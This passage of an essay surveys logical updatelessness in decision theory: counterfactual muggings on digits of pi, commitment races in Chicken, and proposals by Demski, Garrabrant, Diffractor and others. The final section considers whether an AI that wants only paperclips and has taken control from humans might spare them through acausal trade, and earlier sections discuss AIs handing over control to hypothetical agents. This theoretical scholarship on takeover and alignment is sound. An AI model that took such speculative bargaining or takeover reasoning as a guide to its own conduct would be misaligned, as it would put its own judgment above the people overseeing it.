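It is also unclear what such a world would be like. One of Nesov's readers asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit writes down 8, then 3, and gets 38. But someone who works in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 = 9, and still gets 39. Nesov replied by asking *which* 3 × 3 the reader meant. He thought the question makes sense only if it picks out a particular step in a particular reasoner's calculation, which one can then change while leaving the rest alone. If so, the terms of a bargain that depends on false arithmetic are not definite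 until someone specifies whose calculation changes, and at which step.

One of Dai's readers gave no weight to worlds where mathematics fails, but still tried to work out how somebody who cared about them would act. Such a person might make 1 + 1 equal 5 and somehow keep this from conflicting with proofs that 3 − 1 = 2. The reader said the idea felt "silly and wrong", but defended it by arguing that an AI with faulty hardware has to reason about mathematics that differs from its own mistaken results. This argument gives a good reason to want a theory of false arithmetic, but no reason to care what happens to anyone in a world where that arithmetic is true.

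Paying Omega can make sense even when its demand rests on an obvious fact. If Omega set its terms by tossing an ordinary coin, it might have paid out on the same fact had the coin landed differently. But the reward would then be in a possible world, so ordinary updatelessness is enough to justify paying.

Another of Dai's readers thought the sense of absurdity was misleading. An agent that finds itself refusing Omega need not regret it, since refusing saves money in the world it is in. In this reader's view, its designers still designed it badly and were luckier than they deserved, and the agent should want any successor it builds to pay. Someone who rejects logical updatelessness can agree with all of this as advice about successors and still refuse to pay.

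### Choosing a policy before one can reason well

Suppose that a quiz show offers $1,000 to anyone who can say whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, and that the calculation costs nothing. A guess is worth $500, while calculating first is worth $1,000. Suppose that the agent will also face counterfactual mugging with the same digit. If it acts on the result there, it refuses to pay when asked and loses the deal. By a logical prior that makes odd and even equally likely, the possible policies are worth:

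| Policy | Quiz | Mugging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the digit in both | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Ignore the digit in both | $500 | $4,950 | $5,450 |
| Act on it in the quiz only | $1,000 | $4,950 | $5,950 |

Soto calls this a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of being updateless. He acknowledges in a footnote that an updateless agent that foresees both situations avoids the trade-off by adopting the last policy. But he worries that agents rarely foresee in detail which situations they will meet or which facts will matter in them.

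An agent could adopt a general rule for all the situations it failed to foresee. If a fraction s of them are like the quiz and the rest are like the mugging, acting on the digit is worth 1,000 × s on average, and ignoring it is worth 500 × s + 4,950 × (1 − s). Acting on it is better when s is above about 0.91. That condition is surely met in ordinary life, where occasions for using arithmetic are far more common than encounters with Omega. One of Soto's readers was willing to accept the loss from logical muggings for this reason. Soto answered that bargaining between agents often has the same structure as the mugging. The reader then asked for a bargaining case in which logical updatelessness would help, because it seemed to do harm in Soto's own examples.

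An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the strategic benefit is already gone. If it doesn't, Soto argues, the agent is just being updateless.

A policy chosen early also depends on the agent's early probabilities, which may be mistaken. Suppose an agent fixes its logical prior just after a hasty argument has made it 99 per cent confident that a certain digit is odd. Omega will give it $10 if the digit is odd, provided that it would pay $500 if the digit were even. By the agent's prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $500, or $4.90. Another minute's thought would have shown that the argument was worthless, and at even odds the same policy is worth −$245. The digit turns out to be even. An agent that updates on its calculations keeps its $500, while the updateless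 agent pays because of a mistake it has since discovered.

A defender could say that the agent should have planned for such discoveries by adopting a policy of ignoring any weight that came from a bad argument. That policy is sensible, but it requires the agent to distinguish learning that its weights were unreasonable from learning that it lost a fair bet. The agent can easily do this with a coin, because it can inspect the coin without looking at how it landed, but in mathematics the reasoning that corrects a bad estimate is often the same reasoning that settles the question.

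A reader of Slepnev's post doubted that UDT could handle limited reasoners. The theory recommends finding the best policy and following it, but in general only an agent with unlimited time can be sure of finding it, and such an agent has no logical uncertainty. When another reader proposed modeling an agent with limited computing power, the reply was that the problem is trickier still and calls for an agent with unlimited computing power that briefly takes on the preferences of a limited one.

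Unpublished results by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, which Soto mentions, give some grounds for optimism. According to these results, good updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run, assuming the agent's surroundings contain few facts that it would be better off not learning. Whether that assumption is safe depends mostly on what the other agents are like.

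### When to freeze the prior

An agent that keeps its logical prior forever must have that prior fixed at some point. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) assumes that a "stupid" agent, one that cannot calculate the logical coin's outcome, should agree to pay. But an agent can be more or less stupid, and somebody has to decide which degree of ignorance will govern everything it does later.

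One commenter on Slepnev's post worried that two updateless agents might fail to cooperate just because their values were fixed at different times. Suppose one team finishes a staples maximizer on Monday, before anyone has calculated the millionth digit of pi. Another team finishes a paperclip maximizer on Friday, having read on Thursday that the digit is odd. The staples maximizer gives each parity a weight of one half and would accept Dai's bargain. The paperclip maximizer gives the even world no weight and refuses. Both agents are fully updateless and now know the digit, but they miss a deal that each would have accepted if the second team had not read about the digit before finishing its agent.

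As one reply pointed out, an agent with a fixed date is already consistent over time because it never disagrees with its later self, but this doesn't help two agents with different dates. Using the programmers' knowledge to decide, as one participant in the earlier discussion proposed, doesn't help either, because the programmers in this example are the source of the difference.

The ordinary prior is also arbitrary, since it depends on the choice of a universal machine, but it at least has a clear starting point, before any observation. Mathematics has no comparable starting point, because an agent that knew no mathematics could not multiply a weight by a utility and so could not compare policies. Every usable logical prior therefore contains some mathematics, and no principle proposed so far determines how much.

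Nesov's approach to coordination might remove the need to choose a moment, because the agents only have to find what they have in common now, even if they never shared a state of knowledge. The Friday machine would then set aside whatever its partner doesn't know.

But this answer requires deciding who counts as a partner. The actual staples maximizer knows the digit, so if it is the only partner, the paperclip maximizer keeps the universe. If the impossible staples maximizer also counts, they must both ignore the digit. And if beings who have "verified" a false digit of pi count, it is hard to see why beings who have "verified" that 2 + 2 = 5 should not. The agents would then have hardly any arithmetic left to reason with.

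### Commitment races

Omega offers fixed terms and wants nothing for itself. Other agents choose their own policies, and Soto thinks that updatelessness can make dealings with them worse. His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs to one driver might be:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
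| Swerve | 2 | 1 |
| Go straight | 3 | −10 |

A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then picks his best response, will never crash. But if the other driver knows this, she will commit to going straight, and he will swerve and get a payoff of 1. He would have done better to commit first. In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others will do.

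Agents can learn about one another by thinking as well as by watching. In a game of Chicken, a driver who thinks about the other driver's incentives may realise that she has probably already committed to not swerving. His best response is then to swerve, and he may wish he had not thought about it. Drivers therefore have an incentive to commit early in what decision theorists call logical time, which orders events by how much reasoning precedes them rather than by the clock.

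Suppose each driver initially believes that if he commits, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will foresee it and swerve. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7. If he expects to get 1 by waiting, he commits. The other driver reasons the same way, so they crash and each gets −10. If one driver had started at 80 per cent, committing would have been worth only 0.4 to him, and he would have waited and swerved. Whether they crash thus depends on beliefs they held before they had thought much.

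A driver who updates on his own reasoning will swerve once he works out that the other driver has committed to going straight. A logically updateless driver will swerve only if his policy already tells him to in that case. His policy looked best by his logical prior, and learning that the other driver is equally stubborn does not change that prior.

One of Soto's readers could not see how updateless agents could race, because each runs a fixed program and its deliberation only reveals what it was always going to decide. Soto agreed that there is already a fact about what each program will do. But neither agent knows this fact while it is deliberating, and each may think that its own choice affects what the other will conclude from imperfectly simulating it, which is enough to make stopping early look attractive.

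There is also little reason to expect agents to start with compatible beliefs. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that advanced AI systems might all prefer some agreement to conflict but still insist on different agreements, and that there is no strong reason to think their ways of bargaining would converge on the same notion of a fair demand.

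Soto also suspects that agents that stake everything on their early beliefs might not last long. He compares them to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. If a bet on a fair coin triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails, a gambler who bets everything ten times has an expected wealth of about 58 times his original money, but only one chance in 1,024 of ending up with any. A gambler who bets a quarter of his money each time, as the Kelly rule recommends, ends with about 1.8 times the original after five wins and five losses. Soto admits, though, that agents that always respond to what others have done may lose most of their resources to bullies. He does not claim to know which kind of agent would do better.

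### Soto's exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that he did not recognise updatelessness in the picture of an agent that refuses to learn or is terrified of information. An updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so news cannot turn it against its past self or its counterparts in other worlds. He wrote that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent punishes it for having learned something and accepts a loss to do so.

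Soto agreed with this account of learning. He had described updateless agents as "scared" of information to make the idea vivid for general readers, and said his argument did not depend on that description. An updateless agent has to decide beforehand which of its actions will depend on which facts. Letting an action depend on a fact allows a better response in some situations but invites exploitation in others, and Soto thinks no rule for deciding when to do so is right for every prior. Two agents with different priors can therefore both follow UDT and still crash.

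He shared the intuition in favour of updatelessness, but had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs or notions of fairness that would let them coordinate. He asked Yudkowsky to point him to one.

Soto also anticipated the reply that superintelligences would be clever enough to find a solution. Greater intelligence helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. It may not help an agent beat a copy of itself, because the opponent improves at the same rate. Soto thought that reaching fair agreements was more like playing against a copy, since better reasoners are also better at finding ways to get slightly more than their share. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would easily avoid commitment races.

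Yudkowsky's point answers the objection that updateless agents must fear knowledge, and Soto accepted it. It does not answer the objection that agents with different priors will choose incompatible policies, though that may not be a reason to update. Another reader suggested that the real obstacle is game theory, because decisions among several agents cannot in general be reduced to one agent's decision, and Soto largely agreed. Agents that update can also race to commit if they have contracts or machines to bind themselves. Updatelessness makes the race easier to enter, since an agent can commit itself without any such device.

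To discourage bullies, one contributor proposed that a driver who discovers that the other is committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too, just often enough to make her regret her commitment. If he goes straight with probability x, her expected payoff is 3 × (1 − x) − 10 × x. When x is above 1/13, this is less than the 2 she could have had if both had swerved. At x = 1/13, his own expected payoff is about 0.15, compared with 1 for always swerving, so he loses little overall as long as few people test the policy. Soto liked the idea but doubted that it would end the race. The other driver might adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose notion of fairness differs from hers, and whether it is wise to resist her again depends on what each driver believed at the start.

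### Dai's doubts

By 2023, Dai had become unsure whether UDT, his own theory, was even on the right track, as he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had perhaps been wrong to present functional decision theory as a clear advance. He also thought philosophers might have been more interested if told that this line of thought turns one major open problem, Newcomb's, into many.

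One of these problems is that updateless agents sometimes do worse than causal ones. Suppose nine tenths of a large population are updateless, the rest follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. The updateless players cooperate, since this gives them 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and they would get only 1 if they all defected. The causal players defect and get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. Dai asked what this implies. It makes it harder to recommend updateless decision theory on the ground that its followers get higher payoffs, though it does not show that the updateless players chose badly, because they would have got less by defecting.

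His doubts about mathematics are more direct. Commitment races extend into logical time, and he did not see how to make "the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness" work. He also considered it an open question how to define what would follow from a false mathematical statement, and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list.

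Dai was also unsure how the theory could guide human beings. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own program and inputs, so how another agent's choice depends on its own is a well-defined mathematical problem. People have no such access to their own minds. A person deciding whether to give something up for an agent in an impossible world would have to estimate that dependence without knowing their own program or the other agent's.

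## Positions between full and no logical updatelessness

Several researchers have proposed procedures that fall between an agent keeping its logical prior forever and abandoning it after every calculation. Three tests show how these procedures differ. Each test uses a different distant digit of pi, which the agent has time to calculate before it acts.

- In the quiz, the agent gets $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even.
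- In the mugging, the digit is even, so Omega asks for $100. On an odd digit it would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays on an even one. A policy of paying is better if the agent's weight for "odd" is above 1/101.
- In the staples bargain, the digit is odd and a paperclip maximizer controls the universe. A policy of handing over control is better for it if its weight for "even" is above about one in ten billion.

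An agent that updates on everything wins the quiz, refuses Omega and keeps the universe. A fully updateless agent that gives odd and even equal weight, and has foreseen all three situations, also wins the quiz, but it pays Omega and hands over the universe.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

In the simplest compromise, the agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. It therefore pays Omega after an ordinary coin toss, but in the three tests it acts just like an agent that updates on everything.

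One of Soto's readers favoured this rule because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly and still lets the agent cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems people might actually face. The reader also noted that an agent that foresaw a logical mugging could build a second agent that would pay.

Soto's objection that calculation and observation have no sharp boundary still matters here. This reader suggested counting whatever comes in from outside as observation. Under that rule, an agent that worked out the digit itself would refuse Omega, while one that read the same digit off a calculator would pay. It seems more sensible to count anything the agent could have worked out as calculation, but then the rule depends on the agent's computing power. The reader thought that agents could discuss borderline cases they classified differently.

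Soto was more worried about other agents. Even if everyone drew the line in the same place, some might gain by committing before they calculated. He would update on calculations if he were sure that everyone else would, but he did not think this very likely. He also pointed out that an agent has to decide, before it has thought much about anything, whether to build a successor that pays, so the successor may be a bad one.

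An agent of this kind may still pay when the reward depends on a mathematical falsehood, if it is unsure how Omega chose the statement. In the discussion of Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), one participant imagined that Omega asks for $1 and says it would have given $100 if the second prime number had been 4. He thought the agent should consider how Omega picked this statement, which is an ordinary fact about the world, rather than pretend to be ignorant about primes. If Omega draws statements fairly from a list in which half are true, an agent that always pays does well on average. If Omega searches for complicated false statements, the agent should never pay, even when it cannot tell that they are false.

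### Choosing a policy early and calculating later

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes what goes wrong when an agent relies on its latest mathematical beliefs. The agent can take $5 or $10. It knows the value of a certain bit, 0 or 1, which a much more powerful predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. But when the bit is 0, an agent that uses this knowledge sees no reward to be had and takes the $10. A predictor that expects this withholds the reward when the bit is 1. (The predictor can ask what the agent would do in either case without assuming anything it knows to be false, so the example avoids the difficulty that Omega had with the digit of pi.)

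Demski proposed a remedy in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, the program that prices mathematical statements like shares in a market, and has four steps:

1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Use its prices to estimate the expected utility of various policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's *later* prices as input and returns an action.
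3. Select the policy with the highest estimate.
4. Run the inductor for much longer, give the policy the new prices, and do what it returns.

Suppose the short run assigns a price of 50 cents to both "odd" and "even" in all three tests. For the quiz, the agent selects the policy of reading the later price and answering accordingly, which it expects to be worth $1,000. For the mugging, it selects a policy of paying, which is worth $4,950 at the early prices, and for the staples bargain, a policy of handing over the universe. The agent thus does what full updatelessness recommends in every test, and still learns the digits. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev similarly suggested spending a small fixed time on choosing a successor program and then running it.

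If the short run lasts too long, the inductor will already have determined the digit, and the agent will refuse Omega and keep the universe. In another of Demski's examples, the agent must not even know that it exists. A creator who wants flowers planted runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant them, but never having existed would be worse. It will choose to plant if it selects its policy before it can infer that somebody has run it. That may be impossible if it starts out with facts about itself.

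If the inductor runs too briefly, its prices may be absurd. It might still price "2 + 2 = 5" at one cent, for example. A paperclip maximizer that selected its policy then would hand over the universe in a staples bargain that depended on this sum, because one cent is far above the threshold of one in ten billion.

Nor does an agent simply become wiser for a while and then too well informed. Demski raised the case of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asked how many of the known shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should use. Suppose that Omega picks a number N near 10¹⁰⁰, asks for $100 if N is not prime, and would have given $10,000 if it were. The value of paying changes as the agent learns more:

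| What the agent knows | Probability that N is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| The size of N | 1/230 | −$56 |
| Also that N is odd | 2/230 | −$12 |
| Also that N is not a multiple of 3 | 3/230 | $32 |
| Also that N is a multiple of 7 | 0 | −$100 |

An agent that selects its policy after checking for divisibility by 2 and 3 will pay. If it selects its policy slightly earlier, or after also checking for divisibility by 7, it will refuse. The procedure gives no reason to choose one of these moments over the others.

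Demski regarded the trade-off as real, since an agent that pays on easier logical coins must take crazier possibilities seriously. He complained that policy selection gives no guidance on how long the short run should be, and he called it "just a dirty trick". One reader asked whether a still shorter run could choose how to use the short one, but an inductor with even worse prices would then be making the decision. Demski replied that it seemed better in principle to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction can be serious. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is too ready to update could miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents.

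The selected policy is also fixed. It may be sophisticated enough to identify another policy that would do better and copy it, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self.

He also thought that the procedure fails in a case called Troll Bridge, though he had not checked the argument in detail. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but not if the agent crosses for any other reason. The agent can construct a roundabout proof that crossing is a bad idea. It then crosses only as an experiment, and the resulting explosions seem to confirm the proof. If the early run grows from one problem to the next, shortening it only delays this failure.

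### Keeping only the gains that cost no other branch

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguished problems by who benefits from updatelessness. One of his examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and work out whether box B is full before it chooses. If it acts on the result, it takes both boxes. The predictor is too weak to follow the whole simulation, but it can foresee that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead settles on one-boxing before it simulates anything, the predictor can foresee that too, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

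Demski calls this all-upside updatelessness, because the agent that decides early is richer in the situation it ends up in. The mugging is a case of mixed-upside updatelessness, because the agent that pays is $100 poorer and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in.

The difference matters more for mathematics than for coins, because nobody knows which logical prior is right. In Demski's example, one-boxing is better than two-boxing whatever weights the agent started with. Paying Omega is better only if the agent's starting weight for "odd" was above 1/101, and the staples bargain also has a threshold, however low. Demski wrote in the discussion that choices are much more objectively good if they stay good however the probabilities shift.

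An agent could therefore keep all-upside updatelessness and give up the rest. It would win the quiz, refuse Omega and keep the universe, like an agent that updates on every calculation. But the two agents differ over the weak predictor. The predictor's output is a mathematical fact that the agent can calculate, so an agent that updates on calculations takes both boxes and finds B empty. An agent that gave up mixed-upside cases altogether would also refuse Omega after an ordinary coin toss. Demski mentions that an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, had this combination of results.

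Demski did not recommend stopping there, and suggested one mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that gives some weaker guarantee in mixed ones. A reader objected that any agent offered the chance today to become one that pays tomorrow would accept, so an AI would soon abandon a theory that refuses to pay. Demski answered that full updatelessness might be incompatible with logical uncertainty and that, if so, it helps to break the idea into parts. He wanted an agent ignorant enough to pay Omega but not too ignorant to understand the offer, and he could see no clear dividing line between the two. When a reader later asked about the distinction, he said he still used it but it had not yet led to any significant progress.

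### Why a weak agent cannot plan for a stronger one

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of logical induction, gave a reason for the difficulty. In the usual examples of UDT, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation. It can write out its policy as a table that its later selves can follow without thinking. In the example of the cabinet and the lamp, this table had two rows.

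An agent that is still learning mathematics cannot do this. A table with a row for each combination of answers to just 30 yes-or-no questions would have over a billion rows, and the agent would have to know in advance which questions to include. It has to choose a complicated program instead, one that will know more than the agent does. Slepnev's successor argument avoided this difficulty because his program P faced a single offer and its author had to supply only one bit. A successor that will meet unforeseen offers must judge for itself which ones its author would have accepted.

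Garrabrant therefore classes logical updatelessness with other problems of robust delegation, in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one. In most applications the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. Here, whatever controls the agent has to be simple enough for its early self to understand, and its later, smarter self has to keep serving it. This is a requirement for a solution, not a solution. A successful delegate would calculate the digit for the quiz but still act from its author's state of ignorance in the other two tests.

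Garrabrant also tried to build an updateless agent from a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that receives no theorems. One part of the agent derives mathematical facts. Another part uses only the universal inductor's probabilities to choose a policy for responding to each possible output of the first part. Because the inductor receives no information that ordinary arithmetic is true, one might expect its probabilities to leave the digits of pi uncertain.

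However, a universal inductor that has run for long enough predicts the digits anyway. It favours sequences that have short descriptions, and a short program can print pi. A sequence that matches pi until the millionth digit and then departs from it needs a longer program, which has to record where the change comes. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so by a rough estimate the altered sequence has at most about a millionth of the weight. That is far below 1/101, so the agent refuses Omega. (A millionth is still well above one in ten billion, so the same agent might hand over the universe in the staples bargain despite being almost sure of the digit.)

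Garrabrant's diagnosis was that universal induction represents uncertainty about which mathematical theory one is in, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about what a particular calculation will output.

### Updating on what the predictor holds fixed

In *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), Diffractor followed a universal inductor through a mugging in more detail. Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit of pi has one value and asks for $1 if it has the other. If the digit favours the inductor, and the inductor is advanced enough to predict this, it adopts a policy of paying because it is almost certain that it will never have to. If it predicts that the digit will go against it, it adopts a policy of refusing. If Omega accepts these policies as they stand, the agent gets $2 when the digit favours it and loses nothing otherwise.

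Diffractor concluded that the problem is unfair because it rewards the details of how an agent thinks instead of what the agent does. If the digit were different, the agent's calculation of it would arguably be different too, so Omega would have to alter that calculation. But a universal inductor contains traders that calculate pi in countless ways, some of them encrypted and some with checks against tampering. Omega could alter the most obvious calculations and miss the rest. Two inductors with equally good beliefs might then receive different rewards because one of them happened to calculate pi in a form that Omega failed to recognise.

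Diffractor drew a more useful rule from a related example. In this mugging, an agent with a policy of paying gains $2 if a bit is 1 and loses $1 if it is 0. Before the mugging, the agent may look at a clue, equally likely to be 1 or 0, that matches the bit 75 per cent of the time. If it doesn't look, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and the clue is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying is worth −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. Looking therefore raises the expected gain to 0.5 × $1.25, or about $0.63.

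The agent gains by looking at the clue only if Omega keeps the clue the same when imagining the bit coming out differently. If Omega changes the clue too, the agent should choose its policy before looking. Diffractor's rule is therefore to update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual, then select a policy. This gives policy selection the guidance that Demski found missing, at least when the agent knows how the predictor works. In the prime-number mugging, for instance, the agent should use the fact that N is odd if the prime Omega imagines is also odd.

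By this rule, the agent calculates the digit for the quiz. In the mugging, Omega's counterfactual changes the digit, so the agent chooses its policy as if it had not calculated the digit, and it pays. But if the agent could detect that Omega was running an altered copy of it, Diffractor would have it pay only as the copy. The rule does not determine what happens in the staples bargain until someone specifies how each maximizer predicts what the other would do. Diffractor took these cases as a sign that logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing a predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

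### Deferring to a particular past self

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) set out to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. The series distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can work out a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it cannot or did not. An agent that discovers by thinking how its actions affect other branches has made an unplanned observation, so it cannot simply follow its original plan and has to decide which of its past selves to trust.

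According to Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, the agent uses its present beliefs to evaluate an act's ordinary effects on the future, but evaluates its effects on other branches using the beliefs of the latest past self that did not yet know which way things would go. Of the past selves that could still have bound the agent, this one knew the most. The agent does not ask what it would believe if the digits of pi were different. Diffractor holds that this question has no objective answer, and that a self from another branch could not have bound the agent anyway.

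The agent thus wins the quiz with its present knowledge, and it pays Omega if it thought the chance of "odd" was above 1/101 just before it calculated the digit. In the prime-number mugging, it would use everything it had learned about N up to the last moment of real doubt, which makes the choice of moment less arbitrary. It would hand over the universe in the staples bargain only if it had thought about the arrangement, or could have bound itself to it, before it knew the digit. Dai's paperclip maximizer hears the answer as soon as it wakes up, so it may have no past self that met either condition.

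The agent may break these promises if an act's ordinary effects prove far more important than its past self expected when it made them. Diffractor compares this to a promise suited to saving one life, which need not hold when the world is at stake. The theory remains unfinished. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the series lists only five, and in the fourth Diffractor writes that the work so far was not quite enough to build a logical inductor into the theory.

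### Letting the prior change when new possibilities come to mind

Agents can also fail to think of a possibility, as when a player discovers a rule of a board game halfway through. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines what an updateless agent should do in that case. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its policy, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, then switches to whichever policy still available to it is best by that prior. Unlike ordinary updating, this adds a possibility without dropping the ones that the agent's observations have ruled out.

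Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. The predictor foresees her policy and moves before she does, so she plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting it to swerve. When it goes straight, she is surprised and considers for the first time that it may be "crazy", meaning that it goes straight whatever her policy is.

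If the prior Alice should have had assigns probability c to crazy predictors, always going straight has an expected value of −10c, because a normal predictor would have swerved. Swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if c is above 0.1. At c = 0.5, she expects −1, while a closed-minded Alice expects −5.

But a normal predictor can exploit this. If it knows that going straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will go straight, and she will get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be fully protected from such exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, and leave logical uncertainty to future work.

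An open-minded agent does not change its prior just because it calculates a digit, since it had already considered both "odd" and "even". It wins the quiz, pays Omega and hands over the universe. It might change its prior if it realised for the first time that Omega could be choosing digits to suit itself. According to a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) by one of the originators of open-mindedness, the agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors. The agent that became 99 per cent sure of a digit because of a hasty argument could then correct its bad estimate without treating every lost bet as a mistake.

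Demski's own defence begins with a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for $100, always based on the same coin toss. Omega would have given $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that follows UDT pays forever. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses the same digit of pi each time instead of the coin.

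Demski then considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent follows UDT with a prior that incorporates its observations after a delay, so that it eventually takes account of every fact. With a delay of a year, the agent would pay the weekly Omega about 52 times and then stop. It would also pay in a single mugging, or hand over the universe, if it had learned the digit less than a year before. Demski does not claim that rationality requires the rule. He uses it to show that UDT can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad. For example, an agent that starts with a 50 per cent weight on a world of lizards who reward updating may turn down good deals on Earth forever, because no evidence that it is on Earth reduces that weight.

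In his post, Demski considers the objection that an agent with a delay would want to rewrite itself to be fully updateless. He answers that he knows of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. The following year, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. Such results do not show that an agent has a good prior, and Demski's stronger argument concerns the prior. If we were building an AI and could not tell which of two priors better represented human beliefs, we would want it to find out rather than stay updateless about the question. People who are unsure which prior they endorse have the same reason to revise their own.

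Demski also suggests treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain, which might stop a few extreme possibilities from determining every decision. This doesn't support paying in a single mugging, because the branch that benefits has nothing to offer the one that pays. Payment would have to be part of some larger deal between them, which he had not worked out. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists a later post by Demski, *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), among the work on combining updating with updatelessness.

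### Results on the three tests

The table assumes that the agent considered odd and even equally likely before calculating anything. It omits Garrabrant's account of delegation because that account describes a problem, not a procedure.

| Procedure | Quiz | Mugging | Staples bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on everything | Wins | Refuses | Keeps the universe |
| Update on calculations only | Wins | Refuses | Keeps the universe |
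| Select a policy before the digit is known | Wins | Pays | Hands it over |
| Select a policy after the digit is known | Wins | Refuses | Keeps the universe |
| Keep only all-upside updatelessness | Wins | Refuses | Keeps the universe |
| Use a universal inductor that has run for a long time | Wins | Refuses | Unclear; a tiny weight could be enough to hand it over |
| Update on what the predictor holds fixed | Wins | Pays, unless it can tell that it is not an altered copy | Depends on how each side models the other |
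| UDT1.01 | Wins | Pays | Hands it over if an earlier self could have agreed |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Wins | Pays, unless a new possibility changes its prior | Hands it over, with the same exception |
| Eventual Learning | Wins | Pays until the delay ends | Hands it over until the delay ends |
| Full logical updatelessness | Wins | Pays | Hands it over |

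## What this implies for agents with alien goals

Several writers on AI safety have asked whether reasoning like that in the staples bargain, which involves two invented agents, would protect people from a real AI with alien goals. Suppose humans build an AI far more capable than themselves, it turns out to want only paperclips, and it takes control of the future. The humans can no longer reward or punish it. But they might have kept control, and they could then have made some paperclips for it. If the AI judges its policies by its prior, it may have a reason to spare something for the people it has defeated.

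### What humans would have to pay

Let w be the weight that the AI's prior gives to worlds where humans kept control, and 1 − w the weight of worlds where the AI took over. Suppose that both kinds of world contain the same resources and that the AI values every paperclip equally. It considers leaving a fraction s of its resources to humans, who would have spent a fraction x of theirs on paperclips. With r as before for how far the other side's gift depends on the AI's policy, the inequality from the estate trade becomes

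**w × r × x > (1 − w) × s**

If w is 0.1, r is 1 and the AI gives up 0.1 per cent of its resources, then x must be above 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.9 per cent. The price rises quickly as human control becomes less likely or the human response less dependable:

| Weight of human-controlled worlds | Return needed if r = 1 | Return needed if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 9% |
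| 0.01 | 9.9% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | More than humans would have |

The estate trade was attractive because the giver lost 1 from each favour and the other side gained 3. Here the gift is not multiplied, because a galaxy makes as many paperclips in one world as in another. At w = 0.1, humans give up 0.9 per cent of their resources with weight 0.1 and get 0.1 per cent with weight 0.9, so the weighted loss and gain are both 0.09 per cent. Humans who valued resources linearly would only break even if they gave the least the AI could accept, and would lose if they gave more.

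The deal is worthwhile for people who care much more about having something than about having everything. Suppose someone thinks that half the value of a world is secure once humans have 0.1 per cent of it, and that the other half grows in proportion to their share. Under the deal, she gains about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the worlds humans lost and gives up about 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.00045 in the worlds they won.

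### Losing by chance and losing by logic

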